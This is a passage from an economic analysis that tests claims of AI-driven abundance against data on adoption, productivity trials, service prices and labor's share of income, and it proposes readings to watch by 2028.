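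Growth models need the share of work done with AI and the saving on that work, so the estimate of hours is the closest match. The survey puts that share at 6.3 percent of hours, while the model by Korinek and colleagues starts from 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026. If 25 percent of workers had used generative AI in late 2025, rather than 41 percent, and each user's habits were the same, the survey's figure would fall to about 3.8 percent, still more than twice the model's starting value. The level is therefore quite uncertain, and the growth rate is a better guide.

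### Speed compared with earlier technologies

Comparisons of speed need a consistent starting point. The table starts each technology's clock at its first mass-market product or commercial use.

| Technology and start | Early use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, ChatGPT in 2022 | 33 percent of workers after about 2 years | 45 percent after 3.5 years |
| Personal computer, IBM PC in 1981 | About 25 percent of workers after 3 years | About 47 percent after 12 years |
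| Internet, commercial opening in 1995 | | About 40 percent of workers after 6 years |
| Electric motors in US factories, 1883 | Less than 5 percent of factory power after 16 years | Just over half after 36 years |

*The figures for computers come from* Computing Inequality *(Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998), and the internet figure comes from a 2001 survey for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.*

Generative AI reached workers faster than the computer or the internet did. Its lead over the computer is probably larger than the table shows, because the early computer figure includes people who used terminals connected to older, larger machines. The lead is wider still when home use is included. Nearly 40 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI within two years, compared with 20 percent for personal computers after three, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and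 the Future of Work*.

But trying a chatbot is much easier than buying a computer for thousands of dollars or rewiring a factory. Many people already had the phone or laptop they needed, and basic versions were free. Fast adoption is therefore weaker evidence of value than it was for earlier technologies. The electricity figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors, so they are better compared with AI's share of working hours. At 6.3 percent after three and a half years, AI is still well ahead of the motor, though hours and horsepower are not really the same kind of measure.

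### What controlled trials found

Surveys show how often people use AI, but trials are better at showing how much it helps. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) compared customer support agents with and without an AI assistant as their employer gradually introduced it. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues gave randomly chosen software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company access to a coding assistant. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI.

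| Trial | Sample | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 agents | 15 percent more problems resolved per hour |
| Coding assistant at three companies | 4,867 developers | 26 percent more completed tasks, with a standard error of 10 points |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 developers, 246 tasks | Tasks took 19 percent longer |
| METR follow-up, developers from the first trial | 10 developers | Tasks took 18 percent less time (range: 38 percent less to 9 percent more) |
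| METR follow-up, new recruits | 47 developers | Tasks took 4 percent less time (range: 15 percent less to 9 percent more) |

The support agents with the least experience gained the most, while the best agents gained little speed and lost some quality. METR's first trial found a slowdown, possibly because its developers had worked on the same large projects for years and knew the code better than the AI did. Afterward, the developers mistakenly believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

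METR began the follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then many developers used AI agents that write and test code on their own, which made the experiment less reliable. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR also had trouble recording how long developers worked when they ran several agents at once. It thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the one it measured.

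Results from other jobs mostly fall in the same range. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites gains of 12 to 25 percent for management consultants, and a review that puts average gains in real workplaces at 15 to 30 percent. These are large effects for a new tool. The trials are good evidence that AI helps with many tasks, but most used models that are now far behind the best, so they reveal little about what current agents can do.

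### From the task to the firm

Speeding up a task can add little to a firm's output. Suppose a developer spends 30 percent of the week writing code and AI cuts that time by a fifth, saving 6 percent of the week. If the company still takes just as long to test and approve each change, customers may not get new features any sooner. Soto and colleagues give such bottlenecks as one reason why gains in experiments have not clearly appeared in industry statistics.

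Executives report the same gap. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. Those who used AI themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That is more than the modest-gains view predicts but far less than a fast transformation requires.

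Another survey of executives is more favorable. Baslandze and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found gains that executives expected to grow in 2026, especially in finance and high-skill services, as TechInformed reports. But executives perceived larger gains than those calculated from their firms' revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue may take longer to arrive. The same gap would appear if executives overestimated the gains, as METR's developers did.

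Profits do not show a sharp rise from AI either. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. This is weak evidence against abundance, because competition could force companies to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

On the delayed-gains view, reorganization comes before the gains, and in May 2026 Gallup found little of it. Among employees whose organization had introduced AI, 65 percent said it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. About half of all employees work at such organizations, so that 14 percent is roughly 7 percent of all employees. The low figure fits an early stage of reorganization, but it also means that unmeasured investment in new ways of working is probably still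 too small to hide a large boom.

### The largest gain that current use could produce

The survey of hours allows a simple estimate of how much AI could have raised productivity so far:

productivity gain = share of hours worked with AI × extra output in each of those hours

Users are asked how much longer their work would have taken without generative AI. From their answers, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that the time saved equaled 2.2 percent of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024. In the 6.3 of every 100 working hours that involved AI, users therefore did work that would otherwise have taken 8.5 hours, which is about 35 percent more output per hour.

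Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) reports nearly the same result, 33 percent, from an earlier round of the survey. Producing 35 percent more per hour means the same work takes 26 percent less time, which is close to the savings that Acemoglu and Korinek and colleagues took from trials. The estimates differ mainly on how much people use AI, and less on how much it helps when they do.

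| Share of hours with AI | 15 percent more output per hour | 35 percent more | 100 percent more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 percent (now) | 0.9 percent | 2.2 percent | 6.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.5 percent | 3.5 percent | 10 percent |
| 25 percent | 3.8 percent | 8.8 percent | 25 percent |

*Each cell is the total gain in output per hour worked across the economy, not a yearly rate.*

A gain of 2.2 percent, spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, is about 0.6 points a year. That would explain nearly all of the recent pickup in US productivity growth, which is hard to believe because the pickup began before many people used AI and most executives see no effect. The Economist made a similar calculation in February, got 0.25 to 0.5 points for the previous year, and called even that "almost certainly too generous". The calculation assumes that workers use all the time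 they save productively and spend none of it correcting AI's mistakes. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the gain from workers' current use of AI.

Even this ceiling is low compared with what the fast-transformation view predicts. If output per AI hour is 35 percent higher, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent for a single year would require the share of work hours that use AI to rise by about 23 percentage points in that year. The share rose by about 0.6 points between mid-2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If it did not rise, output in each AI hour would have to reach about 2.6 times the normal level.

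### Readings to watch for by 2028

The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues show how fast AI use would grow under the rival views. They start from a lower level than the survey's 6.3 percent, so the table applies their growth rates to the survey figure.

| Scenario | Growth in AI's share of work, mid-2026 to January 2028 | Share of hours expected in early 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 times | About 10 percent |
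| Substantial | 2.8 times | About 18 percent |
| Extreme | 5.4 times | About 34 percent |

A reading of 12 percent or less in the first quarter of 2028 would count against the fast-transformation view. If the survey's typical error is a factor of 1.5, that reading would favor the modest scenario over the extreme one by at least 24 to 1. The share grew by about half between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but by only about a tenth in the final year of that period. It would reach about 10 percent by early 2028 at the average pace since late 2024, or about 7.5 percent at the slower pace of that final year.

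A reading of 25 percent or more would favor the substantial scenario over the modest-gains view by roughly 9 to 1. The evidence would be much stronger if new trials also showed that AI still cuts the time for a typical task by at least a quarter. The total factor productivity (TFP) gain would then be about 5 percent (0.6 × 8.8), more than the modest-gains view allows for a whole decade. High use without such time savings would be compatible with modest gains.

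People who expect a fast transformation could object that this survey measures the wrong things. Agents that work overnight without supervision add nothing to the hours people spend using AI. The question about time saved might not detect them either, because its highest answer is "more than 4 additional hours". Someone whose agents did 40 hours of work last week would choose the same answer as someone who saved five hours. Adding higher brackets and a question about unsupervised work before 2028 would fix most of this problem.

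## Whether services are getting cheaper

When AI saves a law firm time, clients gain only if the firm charges them less or does more for the same money. Official figures show no general fall so far in the prices of the services most exposed to AI. US legal services cost 7.5 percent more in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index*. Meanwhile, *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the cost of getting an answer of a given quality from an AI model has been falling by about 94 percent a year.

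### Why prices should be compared with pay

Prices are the most direct test of abundance because abundance claims are about what people can afford. Productivity can rise while the owners of firms keep the whole gain, but if a service becomes cheaper, customers have received part of the gain. Researchers can measure price changes without estimating how many hours AI saved.

The most useful relative price compares a service with the buyer's pay. Suppose a will costs $600 and the buyer earns $30 an hour, so paying for it takes 20 hours of work. If the price rises 3 percent and the buyer's pay rises 5 percent, paying for it takes about 19.6 hours, so the will has become cheaper for this buyer even though its dollar price went up.

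Comparing prices with pay also gives a baseline for what would happen without AI. In a service that consists mostly of labor, if profit margins are steady:

growth in price ≈ growth in pay − growth in productivity

If lawyers' pay grows 4 percent a year and their productivity doesn't change, legal fees should also grow about 4 percent. If AI doubled lawyers' output per hour over five years, productivity would grow about 15 percent a year and fees should fall about 11 percent a year.

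Comparing one service with another is also useful because it removes most of the effect of general inflation. Headline inflation mostly reflects monetary policy over several years and often reflects energy prices in the short run. US producer prices, the prices sellers receive, rose 6.5 percent in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Wholesale inflation declined last month yet remains stubbornly elevated* (Rugaber, 2026) links much of the increase to fuel costs since the Iran war. AI has also contributed, because demand from data centers helped raise electronic component prices by 4.2 percent in October alone.

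High inflation in 2026 is therefore little evidence against abundance. A later fall in inflation would not confirm Altman's prediction of a deflationary world, because higher interest rates could also lower inflation.

### From chips to a customer's bill

Cheaper computing can lower the price of a model's output, which can lower the cost of a finished task, which can lower what the customer pays. Most of the saving can be lost before it reaches the customer.

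Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply a slower decline for AI chips. US spending on AI computing rose 2.4-fold in 2025, to $219 billion, while the amount of computing rose 3.1-fold, so the cost per unit fell about 23 percent. This calculation holds the rental price of each type of chip constant, so it captures only the move to better chips. Memory is a further cost, and Soto and colleagues warn that it is becoming a bottleneck as models grow.

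The price of a model's output has fallen much faster. Korinek and McKelvey group models by their scores on AI tests. They track the price of the cheapest model in each group on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and combine the monthly price changes into an index.

| Step | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Price per token at a fixed test score | Down 97 percent (35 times cheaper) |
| Length of answers | Up 2.2 times |
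| Price of an answer of fixed quality | Down 94 percent (16 times cheaper) |

Better chips account for only a factor of about 1.3 in the 16-fold improvement. If profit margins stayed about the same, the remaining factor of about 12 comes mostly from smaller models matching the results of older, larger ones.

This index measures the price of abilities that already exist, so a customer who always wants the best model may see no fall in price. High test scores may also not translate into economic value, an important caveat that Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge. Soto and colleagues add that large customers often negotiate private contracts, so they may not pay the posted price.

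For many tasks, the price of the model's output is already too small to matter. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent, to $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Suppose a lawyer costs a firm $200 an hour and takes three hours to review a contract. Terra reads the contract (30,000 tokens) and writes a report (5,000 tokens), and the lawyer then spends an hour checking the report:

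| Method | AI | Lawyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer alone | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Terra, with an hour of checking | $0.12 | $200 | $200.12 |
| The same, after AI prices fall another 94 percent | $0.01 | $200 | $200.01 |
| Terra alone, if nobody had to check | $0.12 | $0 | $0.12 |

The cost of this review now depends almost entirely on how much checking the lawyer must do. A more reliable model, even at ten times the price, would save the firm more than a further price cut. Token prices matter more when agents work for hours, because an agent that used a thousand times as many tokens would cost $120.

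Changes to the software around a model can also lower the cost of a task, and a price index for tokens would not capture the saving. OpenAI reports that better handling of a model's earlier reasoning raised its score on a set of puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut output tokens to a sixth, with no change to the model.

### How much of the saving could reach the customer

Even a large saving on one task may have a small effect on the final bill:

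fall in the bill = task's share of the bill × cost saving on the task × share of the saving passed on

Suppose a client pays $10,000 for legal work, and research and drafting account for $3,000 of that. If AI halves the labor cost of those tasks, the firm saves $1,500, so the bill can fall by at most 15 percent.

| Share of the saving passed on | AI halves the cost of the tasks | AI does the tasks for free |
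|---|---|---|
| All of it | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| Half of it | 7.5 percent | 15 percent |
| None of it | 0 percent | 0 percent |

*Fall in the total bill when the tasks make up 30 percent of it.*

The other 70 percent limits the gain, as in the bottleneck formula. How much of the saving reaches the client depends on competition. If other firms use the same tools and clients can compare prices, a firm that keeps the saving will lose business. If clients find it hard to judge legal work and stay with a lawyer they trust, the firm can keep more of the saving. A firm that charges by the hour passes on the saving automatically, unless it raises its hourly rate.

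A 15 percent saving would also be hard to see. If legal fees would otherwise rise 5 percent a year and the saving were spread over five years, fees would still rise about 1.6 percent a year. AI's effect would show up as an unusually slow increase, and fees would fall only with much more automation.

### What happened to service prices before AI

Cheaper computing did not make important services such as medical care and college cheaper. Between the early 1980s and 2024, US consumer prices roughly tripled, while medical prices rose more than fivefold and college tuition about ninefold. Part of the rise in medical prices may reflect improvements in treatment that the price index does not fully adjust for.

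Legal services also became more expensive, though not evenly. FRED's *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026), which uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data, shows that the price index for business and commercial legal services rose 92 percent, from 100 in December 2014 to 191.7 in December 2025. The index for labor and employment law rose 40 percent over the same period. Consumer prices overall rose a little under 40 percent, so the relative price of employment law hardly changed.

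Nordhaus's data on 89 categories of consumption show that household spending has tended to shift toward whatever was becoming more expensive. This shift lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Six categories related to information technology, including telephone service and internet access, were a partial exception. They became cheaper and took a growing share of spending in every period. But a statistical analysis of the six did not consistently show that spending rose most where prices fell fastest, and rising incomes or new products could have caused the increase. The test also assumes that technology drives price changes, although demand can drive them too.

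If the same pattern holds for AI, living standards will depend mostly on what stays expensive. A household that spends $500 of a $60,000 budget on legal and tax help would save less than 1 percent of its budget if both became free. Much cheaper medical care or housing would help it far more.

### Official prices through late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes prices for several kinds of legal work:

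| Legal service | Price change, March 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Civil negligence | +9.5 percent |
| Business and commercial | +8.4 percent |
| Real estate | +8.3 percent |
| Labor and employment | +8.2 percent |
| Wills, estate planning and probate | +3.6 percent |
| All legal services | +7.5 percent |

*Calculated from the bureau's index values. The 2026 values are preliminary.*

Legal services became more expensive relative to average hourly pay, which was growing by roughly 4 percent a year. Their prices also rose faster than those of other services. Prices of services that businesses buy from one another rose 3.7 percent in the year to February 2026, according to a copy of the official release, *Inflation Producer Price Index PPI FD FEBRUARY 2026*.

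Wills may be an exception. They are fairly standard, AI can draft them well, and their price rose less than half as fast as legal prices overall. But the index for wills did not change from February to December 2025, which suggests that it tracks a small number of firms that rarely change their fees. A rise of 3.6 percent is also far from the large relative fall that would be strong evidence of abundance.

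More than half of the year's increase in the price of legal services came in January 2026, when the index rose 4.7 percent, probably because many firms set new rates at the start of the year. The January 2027 figure will therefore be more informative than those for the months before it.

Other official readings are mixed:

| Service | Exposure to AI | Recent price changes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal services | High | +0.3 percent in September 2026 |
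| System software | High | −12.2 percent in January 2026 |
| Television advertising time | Low to medium | −7.9 percent in February 2026 |
| Outpatient health care | Medium | No change in September 2026 |
| Hospital inpatient care | Low | +0.3 percent in September 2026 |
| Truck freight | Low | +3.8 percent in September, +3.9 percent in October 2026 |
| Air travel | Low | +5.0 percent in September 2026 |

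*Changes from the previous month. The September figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Indexes*, and the exposure ratings are approximate.*

Hospital care is the best comparison for legal services in this table, because fuel prices distort the figures for trucking and air travel. Most hospital care requires nurses and doctors to be present, while much legal work is reading and writing. The two prices rose by the same amount in September. Both also rose in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Indexes* (2026).

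The fall in system software prices in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' January release is the only large one in a highly exposed service. AI could be the cause, since it makes software cheaper to write, but a few publishers changing their prices could also produce a one-month fall. Several more falls would make AI a more likely explanation. The fall in television advertising prices is less relevant because the index measures the price of airtime, which depends on audiences and advertisers' budgets, while AI mainly reduces the cost of making the advertisement.

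The producer price index covers only about 69 percent of the service sector. Its monthly highlights include no figures for accounting, translation or tutoring, although free AI tools compete directly with translators and tutors. Falling prices in those markets could easily go unnoticed.

Overall, service prices rose 2.9 percent in the year to November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 5.0 percent in the year to October 2026, according to official figures reposted on the same page as FedPrimeRate's *Leading Economic Index for OCTOBER 2026* (2026). Fuel explains part of the acceleration, so the acceleration is weak evidence about AI.

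No service exposed to AI has shown a sustained fall in price. This counts against any claim that abundance has already arrived, but it is only weak evidence against future abundance, because AI use is still too low to lower prices much. In the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the time workers saved with AI equaled 2.2 percent of all working hours. Even if lawyers had saved three times as much and passed all the savings on to clients, legal fees would have grown only about 2 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release.

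### What price indexes can miss

The legal figures could miss a real fall in cost if the index follows hourly rates and firms use AI to finish the same work in fewer hours. If a firm raises its rate by 8 percent and cuts the hours by 30 percent, the client's bill falls by about 24 percent (1.08 × 0.7 = 0.756), but the index rises by 8 percent. Data on total bills for standard jobs, such as an uncontested divorce, would show whether this is happening.

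Public services, whose output statisticians estimate mainly from costs, have a similar problem. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) warn that AI could make it worse.

Quality improvements are also hard to record. An AI tool that helps a doctor detect cancer earlier makes an appointment more valuable at the same price. Statisticians should treat that as a price cut, but their methods work best for products with stable, visible features, such as cars. Korinek and McKelvey point out that official statistics rarely show quality-adjusted prices falling by even 20 to 30 percent a year, while the two economists estimate a 94 percent annual decline for AI.

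When price indexes miss improvements in quality, the error can be large for one industry without changing national growth figures much. Korinek and McKelvey cite a finding that official figures overstated US telephone price inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include cell phones. If the same error affected services worth a tenth of GDP, measured real GDP growth would be about 0.23 percentage points a year too low. That could hide most of the gains the modest-gains view predicts, but it would be far too small to hide double-digit growth. Indexes can also miss declines in quality, such as when a company replaces its support staff with a chatbot that cannot solve customers' problems.

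An error in measuring the price of AI often has no effect on GDP. A law firm's purchase of AI is a cost of producing legal services. If statisticians underestimate how much AI the firm received, they will credit too little output to the AI company and too much productivity to the law firm, and the two errors cancel. Nordhaus therefore looked for a hidden computer boom in the industries that use computers, and he found none.

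Official price statistics can omit free products entirely. If a lawyer charges $400 for a simple will and half of the customers switch to a free chatbot, the average cost of a will falls to $200, but an index of lawyers' fees does not change. This may be the most important gap in the official figures, because the customers who gain most are the ones who stop buying the service. Measuring how many people have a valid will and what they paid for it would reveal the change.

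### Whether missed benefits could rescue an abundance claim

Most people who use AI pay nothing for it. In May 2025 ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users, according to Coyle and Poquiz. They list several ways statisticians could value the free service: by the cost of providing it, by the price of the paid version, or by experiments in which people choose between keeping a service and receiving money.

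Valuing free chatbots at the price of the paid version gives a small total. If 150 million Americans each got $20 a month of value from a free chatbot, that would be $36 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of US GDP. Experiments give larger totals. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had given Americans about $97 billion in benefits in 2024 beyond what they paid, or about 0.3 percent of GDP.

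These amounts are too small to make ordinary growth transformative. Raising growth from 2 to 10 percent for one year would require additional benefits worth about $2.3 trillion, or nearly $9,000 for every US adult. Keeping growth at 10 percent would require another, slightly larger increase the next year.

Someone who expects much more from AI could reply that its free services will soon be worth far more than a chatbot is today. A free service that reliably did the work of a doctor might be worth thousands of dollars a year to a person without insurance. People already value some free services highly. In experiments that Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers published in 2019, the median user would have needed about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. That amount multiplied by the number of US adults is more than a tenth of GDP.

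But the same result weakens the comparison with history. If GDP leaves out most of the value of AI, it also left out most of the value of search engines and antibiotics. Coyle writes in an essay for Arab News, *A world of abundance?*, that the measured income gains from steam and electricity were surprisingly modest, although both were clearly transformative. To show that AI is raising living standards faster than ever before, its supporters would also have to count the benefits of earlier technologies that GDP missed.

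These experiments can also overstate benefits, because some people value a service mainly because everyone else uses it. In the study Acemoglu cites, social media users would have paid for everyone to leave the platforms together. AI might have similar effects if, for example, job applicants needed it only because their competitors used it.

Benefits that GDP misses can therefore support a claim that AI has made people better off, but not a forecast of double-digit GDP growth. Coyle and Poquiz also expect measured output to fall in some cases where people become better off, such as when an accurate chatbot replaces an unnecessary medical appointment.

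Time saved would still be a usable measure when a service is free. Coyle and Poquiz recommend more detailed surveys of how people spend their time at work and at home, since AI should shorten chores such as planning a trip or filling in forms. A supporter of abundance claims could predict, for example, that Americans will spend a fifth less time on household paperwork in 2029 than in 2025. Anyone could check that prediction against the American Time Use Survey, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes every year.

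## Labor's share of income, wages and jobs

Cheaper services help people less if their pay falls too. In the third quarter of 2026, US workers received 53.0 percent of nonfarm business output as pay and benefits, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Most of the decline since 2000 happened before 2010, so AI cannot be its main cause. Employers have hired fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, but overall unemployment has stayed low.

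### What can lower the labor share

Automation lowers the labor share when machines take over work that firms used to pay people to do. The share can also fall without any new technology. Suppose a firm pays its workers $60 of every $100 it produces, then raises its prices by 10 percent without losing customers. The workers still receive $60, but the same output sells for $110, so the labor share falls to about 55 percent.

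| Cause of a fall | Example | What else should change |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Software does work that clerks used to do | Productivity rises, and pay or hiring weakens most in exposed jobs |
| Market power | Firms charge more above their costs | Profit margins rise without faster productivity growth |
| Housing | Rents take a larger part of national income | The labor share outside housing stays the same |
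| Accounting | Statisticians start to count software as investment | The share falls in past years too, though nobody's pay changed |
| Business cycle | Profits recover from a recession before pay does | The fall reverses within a few years |

When statisticians count a firm's software as investment, they add its value to output and credit the addition to capital, which lowers labor's measured share. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) attributes the entire long-run fall in the US labor share to counting software, research and similar products as investment.

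### When cheaper machines raise labor's share

Cheaper machines do not always hurt workers' share. In the formula behind Nordhaus's tests, growth in effective capital (machines multiplied by their productivity) raises labor's share if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is below 1, because workers become the scarce input. The table starts from a labor share of 60 percent:

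| σ | Labor share after effective capital per worker doubles | After it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 percent | 94 percent |
| 0.8 | 64 percent | 73 percent |
| 1 | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| 1.25 | 57 percent | 49 percent |
| 2 | 51 percent | 32 percent |

This calculation assumes that machines only get better at work they already do. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, when AI takes over a new task, the pay for that task goes to capital. If AI takes over tasks that account for $10 of every $100 of spending, without lowering their cost, the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent. If AI later does those tasks for a quarter of the cost and σ between tasks is 0.5, spending on them drops from $10 to $5 and the labor share recovers to about 53 percent (50 ÷ 95). If AI did them for free, the labor share would reach about 56 percent (50 ÷ 90).

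A steady labor share can therefore hide a lot of automation, if machines are also getting cheaper at the work they already do.

### The US record and its disputes

Economists disagree on when labor's share began to fall. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after World War II and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The investment firm PIMCO says the decline began in the 1980s and has been steeper since the 2000s. It blames technology that let companies move production to countries with cheaper labor. A chart in Phillips' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010.

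Some of the decline in labor's share may come from how statisticians treat business owners' income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has to estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) traced about a third of the fall to that estimate. Company owners also have tax reasons to take their pay as profit. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributes about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share since 1978 to this practice. The two findings concern different measures, so they cannot be added together.

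Another dispute is whether to subtract depreciation, which uses up part of capital's income before anyone can spend it. Suppose workers receive $60 of $100 in output and depreciation takes $15. Workers then get 71 percent of the remaining $85. If their pay falls to $58 while depreciation rises to $18, their share of total output drops by 2 points, but they still get 71 percent of the remaining $82. Bridgman (2018), in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?*, found a much smaller US decline after subtracting depreciation and production taxes. PIMCO sees a decline with or without subtracting depreciation. The distinction will matter more if firms keep buying AI chips that they replace every few years.

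Rognlie (2015) found in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* that housing accounted for the long-run rise in capital's net share of income in large rich economies. Housing explains less of the change in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor share series, which leaves out the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves.

These disputes are a good reason to distrust claims about the size of the long decline. They matter less for year-to-year changes, because the methods usually stay the same.

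### The readings for 2026

Quartz (2026) reported that the labor share was 53.7 percent in the first quarter, a record low at the time. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the second-quarter share at 52.8 percent. It then called the third quarter's 53.0 percent the lowest on record, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upward.

Employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income also hit a low, falling to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This year is on track to be the only one since 1929 with a share below half. This measure is lower than the business-sector share partly because it doesn't count any self-employment income as pay.

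In the substantial scenario by Korinek and colleagues, the labor share falls by about four points in four years. The table compares that pace with the record:

| Period | Labor share | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960 to early 2026 | 66.2 to 53.7 percent | −0.2 points |
| Early 2000 to early 2026 | 63.9 to 53.7 percent | −0.4 points |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 53.8 to 53.0 percent | −0.8 points |
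| Substantial scenario, 2026 to 2030 | 60.0 to 56.1 percent | −1.0 points |

*The figure for 2000 comes from* Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers**, who cites an older edition of the data. The third row compares first estimates.*

The past year's fall was almost as fast as the scenario's, but it is weak evidence that the scenario is coming true. Labor's share fell by at least 7 points between 2000 and the 2010s, or roughly 0.7 points a year, without modern AI. The latest fall also coincided with a jump in corporate profits, which Crosby reports rose by $401 billion, or 9 percent, in the second quarter. That increase is more than 1 percent of GDP, enough to explain a fall of about a point in the labor share that quarter. Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, found that the return on capital had shifted to a higher level, but Phillips reports that the shift came around the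 pandemic, before generative AI was in wide use.

AI could still explain part of the decline in labor's share. Applied to the mid-2026 estimate of AI use, the formulas of Korinek and colleagues imply that AI has lowered the share by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points since 2024, depending on how much of that use replaces workers.

A comparison with France also suggests that technology was not the only cause of the fall in the US labor share. Employees' pay and benefits in France have stayed near two thirds of nonfinancial companies' value added since the late 1980s. *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (Gutiérrez and Piton, 2020) adjusted the figures for large rich countries to make them comparable and found stable labor shares in all of them except the United States. French firms could buy the same computers and software as American ones, so technology alone is a poor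 explanation for the difference. However, French minimum wages and collective bargaining may have protected workers' share, and they may not protect it from AI. A fall in France's labor share as its firms adopt AI would be better evidence of AI's effect than another record low in the US.

### Abundance and who receives it

Whether output is becoming abundant and whether most people share in it are separate questions. The extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the economy would produce $100 without AI and pay workers $60 of it. With AI it produces $132, but the labor share falls to 45 percent:

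workers' income = 0.45 × $132 = about $60

Output is a third larger and workers as a group receive no more than before. Owners of capital receive about $72 instead of $40.

Many workers own some capital, through a pension or a house, but the poorer half of US households own only about 2.5 percent of household wealth. If the extra $32 went to households in proportion to their wealth, that half would get about 80 cents. Taxes and public benefits could change the result a lot.

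Workers may do worse if AI is less capable. Korinek and colleagues also modeled a case in which AI is as capable as in the substantial scenario but mostly replaces people, creates no new tasks for them and needs capital that is slow to arrive. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, while labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Protecting knowledge workers' income would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. In the extreme scenario it would take a little over a third, because the gain is much larger. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* notes that income shifts toward investors in all three main scenarios.

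A small gap like this between output and pay exists today. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, US output per hour rose 2.2 percent while hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, fell 0.1 percent, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in September. A quarter later, Times of Oman put yearly growth in real pay at 1.0 percent, still less than half of productivity growth. High fuel prices explain part of this, since they reduce what pay can buy. But workers are currently getting a smaller share of ordinary growth, which isn't abundance or evidence that it is coming.

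The labor share is an imperfect measure of who benefits because it counts a chief executive's bonus as labor income and the dividends in a retired nurse's pension fund as capital income. Median household income, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for inflation, would be a better test of whether most people benefit.

### Young workers

If AI is replacing workers, the first signs may be in hiring, because it is easier to leave a job unfilled than to dismiss someone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, separately by age group. In the first version of the paper, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed little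 difference.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job postings covering about 285,000 US firms. It classifies a firm as an AI adopter if the firm had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was roughly 8 to 10 percent lower after six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the difference came from slower hiring rather than layoffs.

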